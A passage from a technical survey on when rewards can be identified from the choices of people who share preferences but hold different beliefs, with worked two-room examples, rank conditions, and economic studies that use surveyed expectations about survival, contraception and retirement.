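
We can solve them by hand. Staying in A and leaving B both aim at room A with the same believed chance of success, and each person chooses them equally often. If we subtract the identity for leaving B from the identity for staying in A, the choice probabilities and the future terms cancel, which leaves

r(A,stay) − r(B,leave) = v(A) − v(B).

The left-hand side is the same for both people because they share a reward, so their value gaps must also be equal. We call this common gap D.

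Next we compare staying in A with leaving it. For person 1, the difference in reward is the log-odds of 0.4 minus the part that the future explains, 0.5 × 0.8 × D. For person 2 it is 0.2 minus 0.5 × 0.4 × D. These must also be equal:

0.4 − 0.4D = 0.2 − 0.2D.

So D = 1. Both sides are then zero, which means staying in A is worth as much as leaving it. The same calculation in room B gives the same answer, and room A is worth 1 more than room B. This is the room reward. The action reward, which fitted person 1 perfectly, has D = 0 and would require 0.4 to equal 0.2.

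The matrix has rank 3, as the test requires for two states. If both people believed 90%, the second half of the matrix would repeat the first and the rank would fall to 2. The equation above would become 0.4 − 0.4D = 0.4 − 0.4D, which holds for any D.

The analyst has to use the beliefs people actually hold. Suppose two people use rooms where actions work 90% of the time for one and 70% for the other, but both believe the figure is 80%. Each has log-odds of 0.3 for staying in A. An analyst who uses the true dynamics will find a matrix of rank 3 and solve 0.3 − 0.4D = 0.3 − 0.2D. This gives D = 0, so the analyst will conclude that neither person cares which room they are in.

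The printed pseudocode for the method in Rolland and colleagues' appendix also has two slips. It inverts a matrix that has no inverse, because of the constant, so a pseudo-inverse is needed. Its last step also reverses the sign of the value terms. In the two rooms, the sign error would make room B better than room A by 1. This reward still fits person 1's choices, so checking the fit for one person wouldn't reveal the mistake. But person 1's equation would then make staying in A worth 0.8 more than leaving, and person 2's would make it worth 0.4 more. Computing the reward from each person separately and comparing the results is an easy way to catch the error.

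### Spare equations

With more than two actions, there are many more equations than unknowns. For example, ten states and four actions give 40 equations, of which at most 19 are needed to find the value functions. The remaining equations, at least 21, are restrictions that the data may violate. If the two people have different rewards, or the analyst has their beliefs wrong, the equations will usually have no solution. Knowing the beliefs therefore makes the assumption of a shared reward partly testable, which it wasn't when beliefs were free to vary.

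The two-room example has only one spare equation, which is a weak check. It requires the log-odds of staying in A and the log-odds of staying in B to add up to the same total for both people. Suppose person 2 cares half as much about room A as person 1 does. Person 2's log-odds would be 0.1 in A and −0.1 in B, and the total would still be zero, so the check would pass. The analyst would solve 0.4 − 0.4D = 0.1 − 0.2D and conclude that D is 1.5 and that both people slightly prefer the act of leaving A to the act of staying, a reward that neither person has.

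### How much disagreement is enough

The rank condition doesn't directly give the number of state-action pairs two people must disagree about, but we can work out a minimum if they have the same discount factor. If we set w₁ and w₂ to the same function w, the value-distinguishing equation holds wherever they agree about what an action does. Where they disagree, it holds only if both beliefs give w the same expected value at the next step. Each disagreement therefore removes at most one of the n free numbers in w. To leave only the constant, they must disagree about at least n − 1 state-action pairs, with n − 1 linearly independent differences between their beliefs. With ten states and four actions, that means at least 9 of the 40 pairs.

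If every state also has at least one action that the two people agree about, this is the whole condition. For those actions, the difference between w₁ and w₂ in each state must equal γ times the difference's expected value at the next step. Since γ is below 1, the difference must be zero in every state.

Adding people can help when their beliefs differ about only a few state-action pairs. For three people, Rolland and colleagues compare the first with the second and the first with the third, stack the two sets of equations, and require a rank of 3n − 1. Suppose three people in the ten-state problem have different beliefs about the same five state-action pairs and agree about everything else. Any two of them provide five differences, which is too few, but all three provide up to ten, which can be enough.

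An analyst can still identify the reward from people who agree about the dynamics if they differ in patience. For two people with the same transition probabilities but different discount factors, Rolland and colleagues simplify the test. The analyst subtracts each action's transition matrix from the first action's, stacks the results and checks for a rank of n − 1. Under the same condition, one person's data identify a reward that depends only on states.

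Cao and colleagues illustrate this in a simulated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They first fitted a reward to one policy, with a discount factor of 0.95. The fit was almost perfect, but the reward was wrong. They then used a second policy, with a discount factor of 0.25, to resolve the ambiguity.

### Things that no action affects

If the state includes an exogenous variable, an unrestricted reward can't be recovered from any number of people, however much their beliefs differ. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, and not on the person's actions or anything else in the state. One example is the weather, which a person's actions don't change even if it affects everything they do.

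To see why, suppose we add to the reward a bonus h(e) that depends only on the weather e. The total future bonus a person expects depends on today's weather and on how they think the weather changes, so optimists and pessimists expect different totals. But each person expects the same total whichever action they take, so the bonus cancels from every comparison between actions, and everyone behaves as before. The analyst can learn whether people dislike walking in the rain, because they can choose not to walk, but not whether they like sunshine for its own sake.

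If the weather has m possible values, at least m numbers in the reward remain free, instead of the usual one. Suppose each of the two rooms can be sunny or rainy, which makes four states and a required rank of 7. If persons 1 and 2 keep their different beliefs about the doors but agree that the weather has an 80% chance of staying the same, the rank is only 6. The bonus for sunshine can't be recovered, but the reward is otherwise determined.

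Data from people who disagree *only* about the weather reveals less about the reward. Suppose two people both believe that the actions work 90% of the time, but one thinks the weather has an 80% chance of staying the same and the other thinks 60%. The rank is then 5. Comparing the two people shows whether the value gap between the rooms changes with the weather, but not how large the gap is. The earlier ambiguity between the room reward and the action reward remains, even if we add more people who differ only in their forecasts.

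Some of the missing information may not matter. For example, a bonus for sunshine has no effect on people's choices if they can't change how much sun they get. It would matter if they could move to a sunnier town.

### Restricting the reward to a few features

An analyst who can't recover an unrestricted reward may be able to recover a simpler one. Rolland and colleagues consider rewards that are weighted sums of d known features of the state and action. They treat the d weights as additional unknowns and add equations that require the reward to have this form. If some combination of the features gives the same reward everywhere, the rank must be 2n + d − 1 for the reward to be recovered up to a constant. If no combination does, a rank of 2n + d is enough to recover it exactly.

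The test uses a standard model of corporate investment. A firm's state consists of its capital and its productivity, each with 20 levels, so there are 400 states. The firm chooses one of 20 investment rates. Productivity is exogenous. The two simulated firms differ only in the standard deviation of their random productivity shocks, which is 0.02 for one and 0.04 for the other.

With an unrestricted reward, the matrix has rank 552, short of the 799 required, which leaves 248 free numbers. The 20 levels of productivity account for only 20 of them. The rest probably arise because the firms agree about how investment becomes capital, just as the two people above agree about the doors and disagree only about the weather.

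Rolland and colleagues then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of three features: the firm's output, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. The required rank becomes 803, the matrix reaches it, and the method recovers the true weights of 1, 1 and −1. The improvement isn't surprising, because the method now has to find three weights instead of 8,000 rewards. The features were also known to be correct, because the true reward was built from them. In an application, researchers would have to justify their choice of features as they would an anchor, since omitting something the firm cares about can produce precise but wrong weights.

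### Predicting behaviour without recovering the reward

Often the analyst only wants to predict how people would act under new dynamics. This is sometimes possible even when the reward remains ambiguous, as long as every reward that fits the data gives the same prediction.

Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for this too. Adding a third person who shares the reward and plans with the new dynamics introduces n new unknown values. If the rank of the matrix rises by exactly n, the new equations only determine those values and can't rule out any reward that fitted the first two people, so all those rewards predict the same behaviour for the third. If the rank rises by more than n, observing the third person would have ruled out some of those rewards, so at least one of them predicts the wrong behaviour.

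The matrix for the two people who disagree only about the weather has rank 5. Adding a third person with another forecast but the same belief about the doors raises the rank to 9, an increase of n = 4, so the analyst can predict that person's behaviour. If the third person instead thinks the actions work 70% of the time, the rank rises to 10. That is an increase of 5, which is more than n, so the analyst can't predict what they will do.

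In one of Rolland and colleagues' simulations, wind pushes the agent one square further on a grid. The state includes the wind's direction, which makes 400 states, and the experts face different probabilities of each direction. The wind is exogenous, so the reward can't be recovered. Adding experts reduced the ambiguity, but experts beyond the fourth didn't reduce it further. With four experts, any reward that fitted them also gave the right behaviour under other wind probabilities.

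Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four is linked to the number of wind directions. This seems right, because if four people's beliefs about the four directions differ enough, any fifth belief is a weighted combination of theirs. But steering worked the same way for all the experts, so these data probably wouldn't support predictions for an agent whose steering had changed.

The investment model also passes the weaker test. The two firms' policies do not come close to determining the unrestricted reward, but they are enough to predict the behaviour of a third firm whose productivity shocks have a standard deviation of 0.6, fifteen times the larger of the first two firms' values.

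A simpler condition is sufficient when people differ only in patience. The analyst can use behaviour under two discount factors to predict behaviour under any third if the dynamics include an action that commutes with all the others, meaning that doing it before or after another action leads to the same distribution of outcomes. Without such an action, the prediction can fail, as Rolland and colleagues show in an example with three states and two actions. But the condition isn't necessary, because prediction still worked in the windy grid, where moves don't quite commute because the edges block some of them.

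### Passing the test by a small margin

Tiny errors in the recorded beliefs can change the matrix's rank. Suppose two people both believe that the actions in the two rooms work 80% of the time, but the analyst records 81% for one person and 79% for the other. The correct matrix has rank 2, but the recorded one has rank 3 and passes the test, even though these people's choices can't identify the reward.

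Rolland and colleagues therefore use a margin of safety based on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it responds to changes in different directions. A singular value of zero corresponds to a direction that the data can't detect, and the constant always provides one. Let σ be the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, and suppose each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the correct one in spectral norm. The correct matrix is certain to pass the test if

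σ > ε √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂).

For persons 1 and 2, σ is 0.191, so the condition is ε < 0.191. An error of one percentage point in a believed chance of success gives an ε of 0.02, so the condition holds for errors of up to about 9.5 points in each belief. This is close to the best possible limit, since with errors of 10 points both people could really believe 80%. When the analyst records beliefs of 81% and 79%, σ is only 0.019, and an error of one point violates the condition.

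If the analyst estimates the dynamics from observed transitions, the number of samples needed to reach a given ε is proportional to 1/ε². Collecting more transitions helps when people know the true dynamics. When people's beliefs are wrong, observed transitions can't reveal those beliefs, and the error ε comes from how the analyst measured the beliefs.

The choice probabilities contain errors too. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of the estimated reward depends on the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest. When this ratio is large, small errors in the policies become large errors in the reward. The ratio is about 11 for persons 1 and 2, but it would be about 115 if their beliefs were 90% and 88%.

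In the two-room example, the estimate of D is the difference between the two people's log-odds divided by half the difference in their believed control. To estimate D with a standard error of 0.1, the analyst needs about 10,000 choices from each person in each room. With beliefs of 90% and 88%, the analyst needs about a million. Even when the rank is right, allowing for an unrestricted reward requires many more choices than a restricted one. An analyst who could safely assume that only the rooms matter would need about 1,000 choices from each of persons 1 and 2 in each room.

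### Choosing whom to observe

An analyst could need less data by choosing people whose beliefs differ more. If person 2 were replaced with someone who believed that the actions work only 10% of the time, about 650 choices per person and room would be enough, instead of 10,000. Existing research covers how to choose which environments to observe people in. If varying beliefs can substitute for varying environments, an analyst could use the same methods to decide whose choices to record next.

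Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an experimenter who can freely set the dynamics and watch an agent act in them. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the agent always acts optimally. Such an agent's choices don't reveal the scale of its reward, so they aim to recover the reward up to a scale and a constant.

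The experimenter first finds the agent's favourite and least favourite states by pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Each round halves the number of candidates. For every remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there permanently and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent shows where that state lies between the two extremes. The experimenter can do this for all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

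Few experimenters have that much freedom. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. An agent that always walks to square x by the shortest path may care only about x, or may also like square y and pass through it when this doesn't lengthen the trip. Moving the walls can distinguish the two explanations. In one of their mazes, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows that y is valuable too.

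Their algorithm picks each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible. They tested it on simulated 10-by-10 mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27, against 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. With a single maze, the best result was an error of more than 5. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) continues this work, and notes that most earlier research on multiple environments aimed to reproduce behaviour in those environments rather than generalise to new tasks.

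Villin and colleagues extend active selection to soft-optimal experts whose rewards may depend on actions. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the experimenter has a fixed list of dynamics to choose from. Their method first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration under the dynamics that would be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that, after the first phase, the worst loss from using the estimated reward anywhere on the list shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects how long the first phase must last, but not this rate.

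In their simulations, choosing dynamics carefully helped most when the list had many similar dynamics and a few unusual ones. It made no difference when all the dynamics revealed the same things about the reward, and when they were all about equally different, the method sampled them almost evenly. On a list of 100 random mazes, a version without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as simple rotation did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal and so wandered at random, which showed that the agent had no preference among the ordinary squares.

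An analyst recruiting people with known beliefs may face a similarly uneven list, where many people expect much the same thing and a few expect something unusual. Villin and colleagues' results suggest looking for the unusual ones early. The researchers also prove that if the new dynamics depend on a part of the reward that nobody on the list reveals, the estimate may be biased there, and more demonstrations from the same list won't reduce the bias.

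## Using measured beliefs

The most direct way to find out what people believe is to ask them. Several large surveys now ask respondents for the percentage chance of events such as living to 75, and economists have used the answers to estimate preferences they assume people share.

### One planning problem for each person

Surveyed beliefs require only one change to the usual method of estimation. Let θ stand for the preference parameters that everyone shares, such as the reward for each state, and Tᵢ for the belief that person i reported. For any trial value of θ, the analyst solves a separate planning problem for each person, using that person's own Tᵢ, and so obtains their soft-optimal policy. The log-likelihood then adds up the log-probabilities of the choices people actually made:

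log L(θ) = Σᵢ Σₜ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ; θ, Tᵢ),

where aᵢₜ is the action that person i took at time t in state sᵢₜ. The estimate is the θ that makes this sum as large as possible. Under rational expectations, one planning problem would serve for everyone. The part of the likelihood that describes which states people reach depends on the true dynamics but not on θ, so it doesn't change the estimate.

In the two-room example, the analyst assumes that only the rooms matter and that room A is worth R more than room B. The log-odds of staying in A are then 0.4R for person 1 and 0.2R for person 2. With unlimited data, the likelihood peaks at R = 1, the only value that matches both people's choices. The analyst who pooled their choices and assumed that both held the 90% belief estimated R at 0.75.

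*Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) sets up a model of work and saving in the same way, with each person's belief about their chance of living to the next age in their planning problem. Economists often can't compute the likelihood of such a model, so they simulate behaviour under many values of θ and choose the one that best reproduces what people did. This doesn't change where each person's belief enters the planning problem.

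### Saving and survival

How fast retired people spend their savings depends on how long they expect to live. *Subjective mortality risk and bequests* (Gan, Gong and colleagues, 2015) studied 1,752 single older Americans, whose average age was 79. A survey had asked them how likely they thought they were to reach an age 10 to 15 years away. The paper converts each answer into an optimism index, which multiplies the risk of death in the official life table at every age. The index averaged 0.66, so people typically thought their risk of dying was about a third lower than the life table implies. Their believed chance of surviving three years averaged 89%, compared with 83% in the life table.

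Gan and colleagues put each person's survival curve into that person's planning problem. They assumed that everyone had the same risk aversion, discount factor and rule for how much they valued leaving money to their children. Starting from each person's non-housing wealth in 1995, they chose the parameters that best predicted wealth in 1998. They then predicted wealth in 2000 for the 1,460 people who still had usable data, and repeated both steps using life tables instead of the surveyed beliefs.

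With surveyed beliefs, the squared error of the predictions for 2000 was 42% lower than with the life table, and the absolute error was 5% lower. Squaring gives large misses much more weight, so a small number of people probably account for most of the 42% reduction. Both figures come from parameters chosen to minimise absolute errors. When Gan and colleagues minimised squared errors instead, surveyed beliefs had no clear advantage. They compared individual curves only with the life table, so the improvement may come from people's average optimism and not from differences between individuals.

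The choice of beliefs also changed the estimated preferences. The discount factor was 0.942 with surveyed beliefs and 1.0045 with life tables. A factor above 1 would mean that people care more about the future than the present. People who expect to live long save more, and an analyst who assigns them a shorter life has to attribute the extra saving to patience. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because these estimates assume an interest rate of 4%. At 3%, the discount factor with surveyed beliefs is also above 1, at 1.005.

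Other studies have found similar effects. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2015), in *YOLO*, report that 68-year-olds have a 71.4% chance of living to 78 but estimate it at 82.4%. They also report that beliefs like these lead retirees in a standard model to keep some of their savings. Koşar and O'Dea describe a study of smokers, who underestimate how much smoking shortens their lives. The smokers appeared much less patient in a model that assumed they knew the risk than in one that used their own beliefs.

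Surveyed beliefs alone couldn't identify the wish to leave a bequest. In Gan and colleagues' model, saving doesn't change how long anyone lives, so survival is exogenous, and data from people who disagree only about survival can't identify an unrestricted reward. Gan and colleagues therefore restricted the reward to a few parameters and assumed that people without children don't value bequests. Whichever beliefs they used, they found almost no bequest motive when they minimised absolute errors, but a strong one when they minimised squared errors.

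### Choosing a contraceptive

The calculation is simpler when people choose once and don't have to plan ahead. If person i thinks the probability of each outcome k is higher by qᵢₖ under one action than under another, the log-odds of choosing the first action are the sum of uₖqᵢₖ over all outcomes, where uₖ is the shared value of outcome k. The survey measures every qᵢₖ.

Delavande (2008), in *Pill, Patch, or Shot?*, used this kind of model to study birth control. She asked women how likely they thought various outcomes were under each method, and combined their answers with the methods they had chosen. The outcomes that mattered most included pregnancy, sexually transmitted disease and a partner's disapproval. The analysis covered only 100 women, mostly American college students, and 97 of them already used modern contraception, so it contained little evidence about why some women don't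 use it.

Miller, de Paula and Valente (2025), in *Subjective expectations and demand for contraception*, estimated a closely related model in Mozambique. They surveyed 651 married women who didn't want a child within two years, and asked what would be likely to happen if they used each method they knew of, or none. Forty per cent of the women underestimated their risk of pregnancy without contraception. The model predicts that correcting this belief would raise contraceptive use by 6.7 percentage points among those women, or 2.7 points overall. Making contraceptives free and always available would add only 1.1 points. Most women also greatly underestimated how well hormonal methods work, but correcting that mistake would make almost no difference.

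The researchers could partly check these predictions. At the end of the interview, they told the women that 17 out of 20 sexually active women who use no contraception become pregnant within a year. Among women who had put their own risk below that figure, the believed risk rose by 23.5 points and the share who intended to use contraception rose by 4.4 points. The model had predicted 4.8 points for a change in belief of that size. The match is encouraging, but the model predicted actual use and the women reported only their intentions.

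### Survey answers as outcomes to explain

Surveys can also ask people what they expect to do. Van der Klaauw and Wolpin (2005), in *Social Security and the Retirement and Savings Behavior of Low Income Households*, studied 230 single men, 363 single women and 525 couples in the United States, most of them in their fifties. Only about a fifth of the survey's respondents had reached 62, the earliest age most people can claim Social Security, so the data contained few choices made at retirement age. But the survey had asked people how likely they were to be working full time after 62, to live to 75 or 85, and to leave a bequest of at least $10,000 or $100,000.

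Van der Klaauw and Wolpin treated these answers as further outcomes for the model to explain, rather than inserting them into each person's planning problem. They chose parameters so that simulated people's expectations varied with age, health, wealth and work history much as the real answers did. The survey also asked what benefits people expected, and the gap between those answers and the model's forecasts helped show how far people expected the rules to change. The fitted model predicts that a 25% cut in benefits would raise full-time work among husbands aged 62 to 69 from 37.8% to 45.2%.

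This approach discards some of the differences in belief that pooling could use. Two people of the same age, sex, health and unobserved type have the same survival belief in the model, even if one reported a 40% chance of reaching 75 and the other 80%.

People's expectations about their own choices depend on both their beliefs and their preferences, just as the choices themselves do. Someone who reports a 20% chance of working after 62 may dislike work or may expect to be ill.

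### What surveyed beliefs leave to assumption

Using surveyed beliefs removes the largest group of unknowns from the problem, but the analyst must assume that people plan with the beliefs they report. Manski considers this assumption weaker than rational expectations because it requires only that people's answers accurately describe how they see their circumstances.

The analyst still needs the right choice formula, shared preferences, and beliefs that pass the rank condition. Koşar and O'Dea also warn that surveys now measure expectations better than they measure preferences or constraints. If expectations are correlated with preferences or constraints, researchers may attribute to expectations the effects of factors they measured badly or not at all.

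A prediction about a new policy needs one more assumption, because the policy may change what people believe. A survey records beliefs under the old policy. Koşar and O'Dea note that the prediction holds those beliefs fixed unless the analyst models how people form their expectations.

### What noisy answers do to the estimate

People round their answers, misread questions and guess. To see how this affects the estimated preferences, suppose that people decide whether to take an action that may bring them some success. Each person believes that acting raises their chance of success by q. Success is worth u to everyone and acting costs everyone c, so the log-odds of acting are

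u·q − c.

Suppose people with q = 0.2 have log-odds of −0.2 and people with q = 0.6 have log-odds of 1.0. The log-odds rise by 1.2 when q rises by 0.4, so u = 1.2/0.4 = 3, and c = 3 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8.

Now suppose the survey records m = q + e, where e is an error unrelated to q or to anything else that affects the choice. The slope of a regression of log-odds on m is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of m:

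u·Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)).

The fraction multiplying u is the *reliability* of the measure, the share of the variance in m that comes from true beliefs. If it is 70%, a large sample gives a slope of about 2.1 instead of 3. Economists call this shrinkage attenuation. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, errors with a standard deviation of 13 points are enough to lower reliability to 70%. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

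The estimated cost is wrong too. If q averages 0.4, the log-odds average 0.4, and a line with slope 2.1 through that point gives a cost of 0.44 instead of the true 0.8. The analyst would underestimate both how much people care about success and how hard they find it to act. The estimates predict that 39% of people who believe acting makes no difference will act, when the true figure is 31%. They predict that 78% of people with q = 0.8 will act, when the true figure is 83%.

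In the two rooms, the same noise makes the action reward, a liking for the act of staying, look more plausible. An analyst who allows for both rewards estimates the value gap between the rooms from how steeply the log-odds of staying in A rise with believed control. With a reliability of 70%, the estimated gap is 0.7 instead of 1, and the analyst attributes the rest of the behaviour to the action reward. With a reliability of zero, the analyst would attribute all of it to the action reward.

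Other errors have different effects. If everyone overstates q by 0.1, the estimated slope stays at 3 and only the estimated cost changes, becoming 1.1. If people report cautiously, so that true beliefs of 0.2 and 0.6 become answers of 0.3 and 0.5, the estimated slope doubles to 6. In a model with many steps, where beliefs affect choices in more complicated ways, noise can bias an estimate in either direction.

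### Correcting for the noise

One remedy is to ask the same people twice. If the errors in the two answers are independent, the answers share only the true belief, so their correlation equals the reliability. If the correlation is 0.7, the analyst can divide the estimated slope of 2.1 by 0.7 to recover the true slope of 3. Averaging the two answers without this correction raises the slope only to 2.47, and averaging four raises it to 2.71.

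The correction fails if people remember what they answered the first time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the two answers will have a correlation of 0.85, and the corrected slope will be only 2.47. If people change their minds between interviews, the correlation will be too low and the corrected slope too high.

An analyst with only one answer per person can still put limits on u. The ordinary regression gives a value that is too low. Regressing the answers on the log-odds and inverting the slope gives a value that is too high if people also differ in their costs. For example, if costs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the two regressions give 2.1 and 3.75. The true value lies between them as long as beliefs, costs and reporting errors are unrelated.

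The other main remedy is a latent-belief model, which treats the true belief as unknown and the answer as a clue to it. The likelihood for person i becomes

Lᵢ(θ) = ∫ p(q) p(mᵢ|q) Πₜ π(aᵢₜ|sᵢₜ; θ, q) dq.

This averages over every belief the person might hold, giving more weight to beliefs that are common in the population and fit the person's answer. If beliefs and errors are normally distributed, the average belief is 0.4 and the reliability is 70%, then the best guess for the belief of someone who answers 0.6 is 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.54. The model still requires an estimate of how noisy the answers are, and asking people the same question more than once gives the most direct evidence of that.

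Gan and colleagues needed a model of this kind because many people gave their chance of survival as exactly 0 or 1, which can't be literally what they believed. They combined each answer with an assumed distribution of beliefs across the population, and used actual deaths in the sample to fit the model. They did this before they looked at saving, so a mistake in the saving model couldn't distort the estimated beliefs. Estimating everything together, as in the formula above, uses the data more fully but lets a wrong assumption about rewards affect the estimated beliefs. Koşar and O'Dea describe a joint model of the ultimatum game that allows for errors in the proposers' reported beliefs. It predicted offers better than rational expectations did, including offers not used to fit it.

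Van der Klaauw and Wolpin's approach avoids the attenuation in a different way. It treats measured beliefs as a variable for the model to explain, so random errors in them average out, which they would not do if the beliefs were used to explain something else.

### Following the same people over time

The calculations above mostly assume that everyone has the same cost of acting. This assumption can be relaxed with surveys that interview the same people more than once. If person i has a constant cost cᵢ, the change in their log-odds between two interviews is u times the change in q, because cᵢ cancels. If u is 3, someone whose q rises from 0.2 to 0.4 should have log-odds 0.6 higher, whatever their cost.

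Bonhomme and Denis, in *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters*, develop this idea for general decisions. They treat a person's belief as part of the state, alongside income and savings, and use changes in belief over time to separate its effect from that of fixed preferences. Their example uses an Italian household survey that asked about expected income in two consecutive waves. They found that beliefs about future income affected how much people spent, even given their current income, and mattered for predicting the effects of a tax. They predict how spending responds when a tax changes both income and expectations, without estimating the reward. Their main analysis assumes that people expect the tax to last and adjust their beliefs fully.

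Noise distorts measured changes in beliefs more than measured levels. Suppose each answer is 70% reliable and people's true beliefs in the two waves have a correlation of 0.8. When the analyst subtracts one wave from the other, most of the real variation cancels, but independent errors don't. Only 32% of the variance in the measured change is then real, and the estimate of u falls to about 0.95. But if people make the same error in both waves, subtracting removes it.

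People may plan for changes in their beliefs. Bonhomme and Denis therefore assume that, given a person's current belief and the current and next values of whatever the belief is about, nothing else helps predict their next belief. This holds for someone who uses Bayes' rule to learn their average income from independent yearly results. It can fail if the person also receives signals that are correlated over time, because the latest signal then helps predict the next one.

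### Transitions the survey leaves out

A planner needs a belief about every state and action, including actions they never take. In the ten-state example, each person's belief consists of 360 numbers, and a survey may measure only two or three of them. The contraception studies come closest to measuring the full belief, because they asked women about each method they knew of and modelled a single choice. In a problem with many steps, the analyst has to fill in most of the belief.

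How analysts fill in the rest of the survival curve can matter a great deal. Suppose a 65-year-old reports a 50% chance of living to 75, while the life table gives 70% for reaching 75 and 35% for reaching 85. If the analyst multiplies the life table's risks by a constant, as Gan and colleagues do, this person has a 13% chance of reaching 85. If the analyst assumes the same risk of death every year, the chance is 25%. Both curves fit the reported 50%, but they imply different reasons to save. Gan and colleagues chose their formula because it had best predicted actual deaths in earlier work, which is good evidence about mortality but weaker evidence about what people expect.

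When some beliefs weren't measured, analysts also fill the gaps by assuming people know the true dynamics. Van der Klaauw and Wolpin had data on people's beliefs about survival and benefits, but estimated changes in health and wages mainly from what happened to people. If people are wrong about health and wages as well, the error will bias the estimated preferences.

Even a perfect survey about next year may miss what people expect after that. Suppose two people both expect their income to fall by 10% next year, but only one expects it to recover. The other has more reason to save, and an analyst who has only next year's forecasts may conclude that this person is more patient. Bonhomme and Denis point out that questions about next period's income don't show how people will revise their beliefs later. Asking about several future years would help, but it would make the survey longer.

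Filling gaps can also make the rank condition look easier to meet than it is. A formula that turns one answer into a whole survival curve creates disagreements between people at ages nobody asked them about, and the rank test treats these the same as measured disagreements. An analyst can check how much the result depends on them by rerunning the test with everyone's unmeasured beliefs set to the same values. If the matrix no longer passes, identifying the reward depends partly on the formula.

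## When beliefs are not measured

Most records of people's choices don't include a survey of what they expected, and with old data it is too late to ask. The analyst then has to infer both beliefs and rewards from the same choices, which requires some information besides the choices themselves, though in the example of the two rooms one fact about one person is enough.

### Ratios without a scale

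Suppose we know that only the rooms matter, but not what persons 1 and 2 believe or how much more room A is worth than room B. The log-odds of staying in A are

0.5 × believed control × value gap,

which comes to 0.4 for person 1 and 0.2 for person 2. Dividing one by the other cancels the gap, so person 1 must believe in twice as much control as person 2. The choices don't tell us how much control that is. A gap of 1 fits if the two believed controls are 0.8 and 0.4, and a gap of 4 fits equally well if they are 0.2 and 0.1.

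Control is a probability and can't exceed 1, which sets a minimum for the gap. If people think the actions work more often than not, person 1's log-odds require a gap of at least 0.8. Another person with log-odds of 0.5 would raise this minimum to 1, but the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, so one extreme person is weak evidence. Without the assumption that people think the actions usually work, the choices don't even determine the sign of the gap. Someone who prefers room B by 1 and thinks the actions work only one time in ten makes the same choices as person 1.

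Some predictions can be made without knowing the scale. If person 2 adopted person 1's belief, person 2 would stay in A 59.9% of the time, whatever the gap is. But if both people learned that the actions always work, they would stay in A 62.2% of the time with a gap of 1 and 88.1% with a gap of 4.

### Where an anchor can come from

If we know that person 1's believed control is 0.8, the gap must be 1. Person 2's believed control must then be 0.4, and the same calculation gives the belief of anyone else who shares the reward. An error in the belief we start from makes the others wrong too. If we wrongly took person 1's control to be 0.6, we would get a gap of 1.33 and a control of 0.3 for person 2, and we would still fit the data perfectly. We could detect the error if we also knew a second person's belief. If the reward may depend on actions as well as rooms, we need at least two known beliefs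 to begin with.

The best belief anchors are choices whose consequences people are unlikely to get wrong. Rawat and Rust describe a study of readers of serialised fiction, who can stop after any episode. Stopping ends the story, so the analyst can be fairly sure what readers expect to happen if they stop. The study also sets the reward for stopping to zero. If that is right, the analyst can work out the value of being at any point in the story directly from how rarely readers stop there.

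Adding a known payment can partly identify the reward. Suppose an experimenter pays person 1 a dollar for every step spent in room A, and the log-odds of staying there rise from 0.4 to 0.6. The dollar added 0.2, half the effect of the room's own appeal, so a step in room A is worth two dollars more to person 1 than a step in room B. The belief cancels out of this comparison. To find the belief, we would still need to know how much a dollar matters to person 1 relative to the noise in their choices.

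Some analysts supply a softer anchor, a prior distribution for people's beliefs. Others assume that people are right on average.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

The assumption that people are right on average is weaker than rational expectations because it allows individuals to be wrong. It holds if their errors cancel out, but not if they share a bias.

Suppose the true control is 0.9, but people believe their control is between 0.55 and 0.65, with an average of 0.6. The average log-odds are 0.3, and the analyst estimates a gap of 0.67. The estimate of each person's believed control is then 50% too high, ranging from 0.825 to 0.975. Because these are reasonable beliefs, the results look normal however large the sample is.

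An analyst who makes the same assumption, that people are right on average, must also predict that correcting the bias will leave the group's choices roughly unchanged, with people staying in A 57.4% of the time. In fact, they would stay 61.1% of the time after learning the truth.

Pooling can therefore average out individual errors, but it generally can't detect one that everyone shares unless the assumption implies an impossible belief. For example, persons 1 and 2 also have an average believed control of 0.6. If we assumed that their average was the true 0.9, person 1's believed control would have to be 1.2, which would show that something was wrong. This only happens when beliefs are spread widely enough for someone to reach the limit.

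Shared errors don't seem rare, since they turned up in both older Americans' beliefs about survival and the Mozambican women's beliefs about contraception.

### Using changes over time

So far we have used choices that stay the same over time. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, show that changing choices can reveal a good deal about beliefs without any survey. They consider people who plan up to a known end date, such as retirement. These people's rewards and beliefs stay the same from year to year, but their choices change because they have less and less future to plan for. As in earlier sections, the analyst knows the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks.

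Write ℓₜ(s) for the log-odds of action a over a reference action b in state s at time t. With λ = 1,

ℓₜ(s) = r(s,a) − r(s,b) + γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b)] Vₜ₊₁(s').

Only V changes over time. Subtracting the previous year's equation therefore removes the rewards:

ℓₜ(s) − ℓₜ₋₁(s) = γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b)] [Vₜ₊₁(s') − Vₜ(s')].

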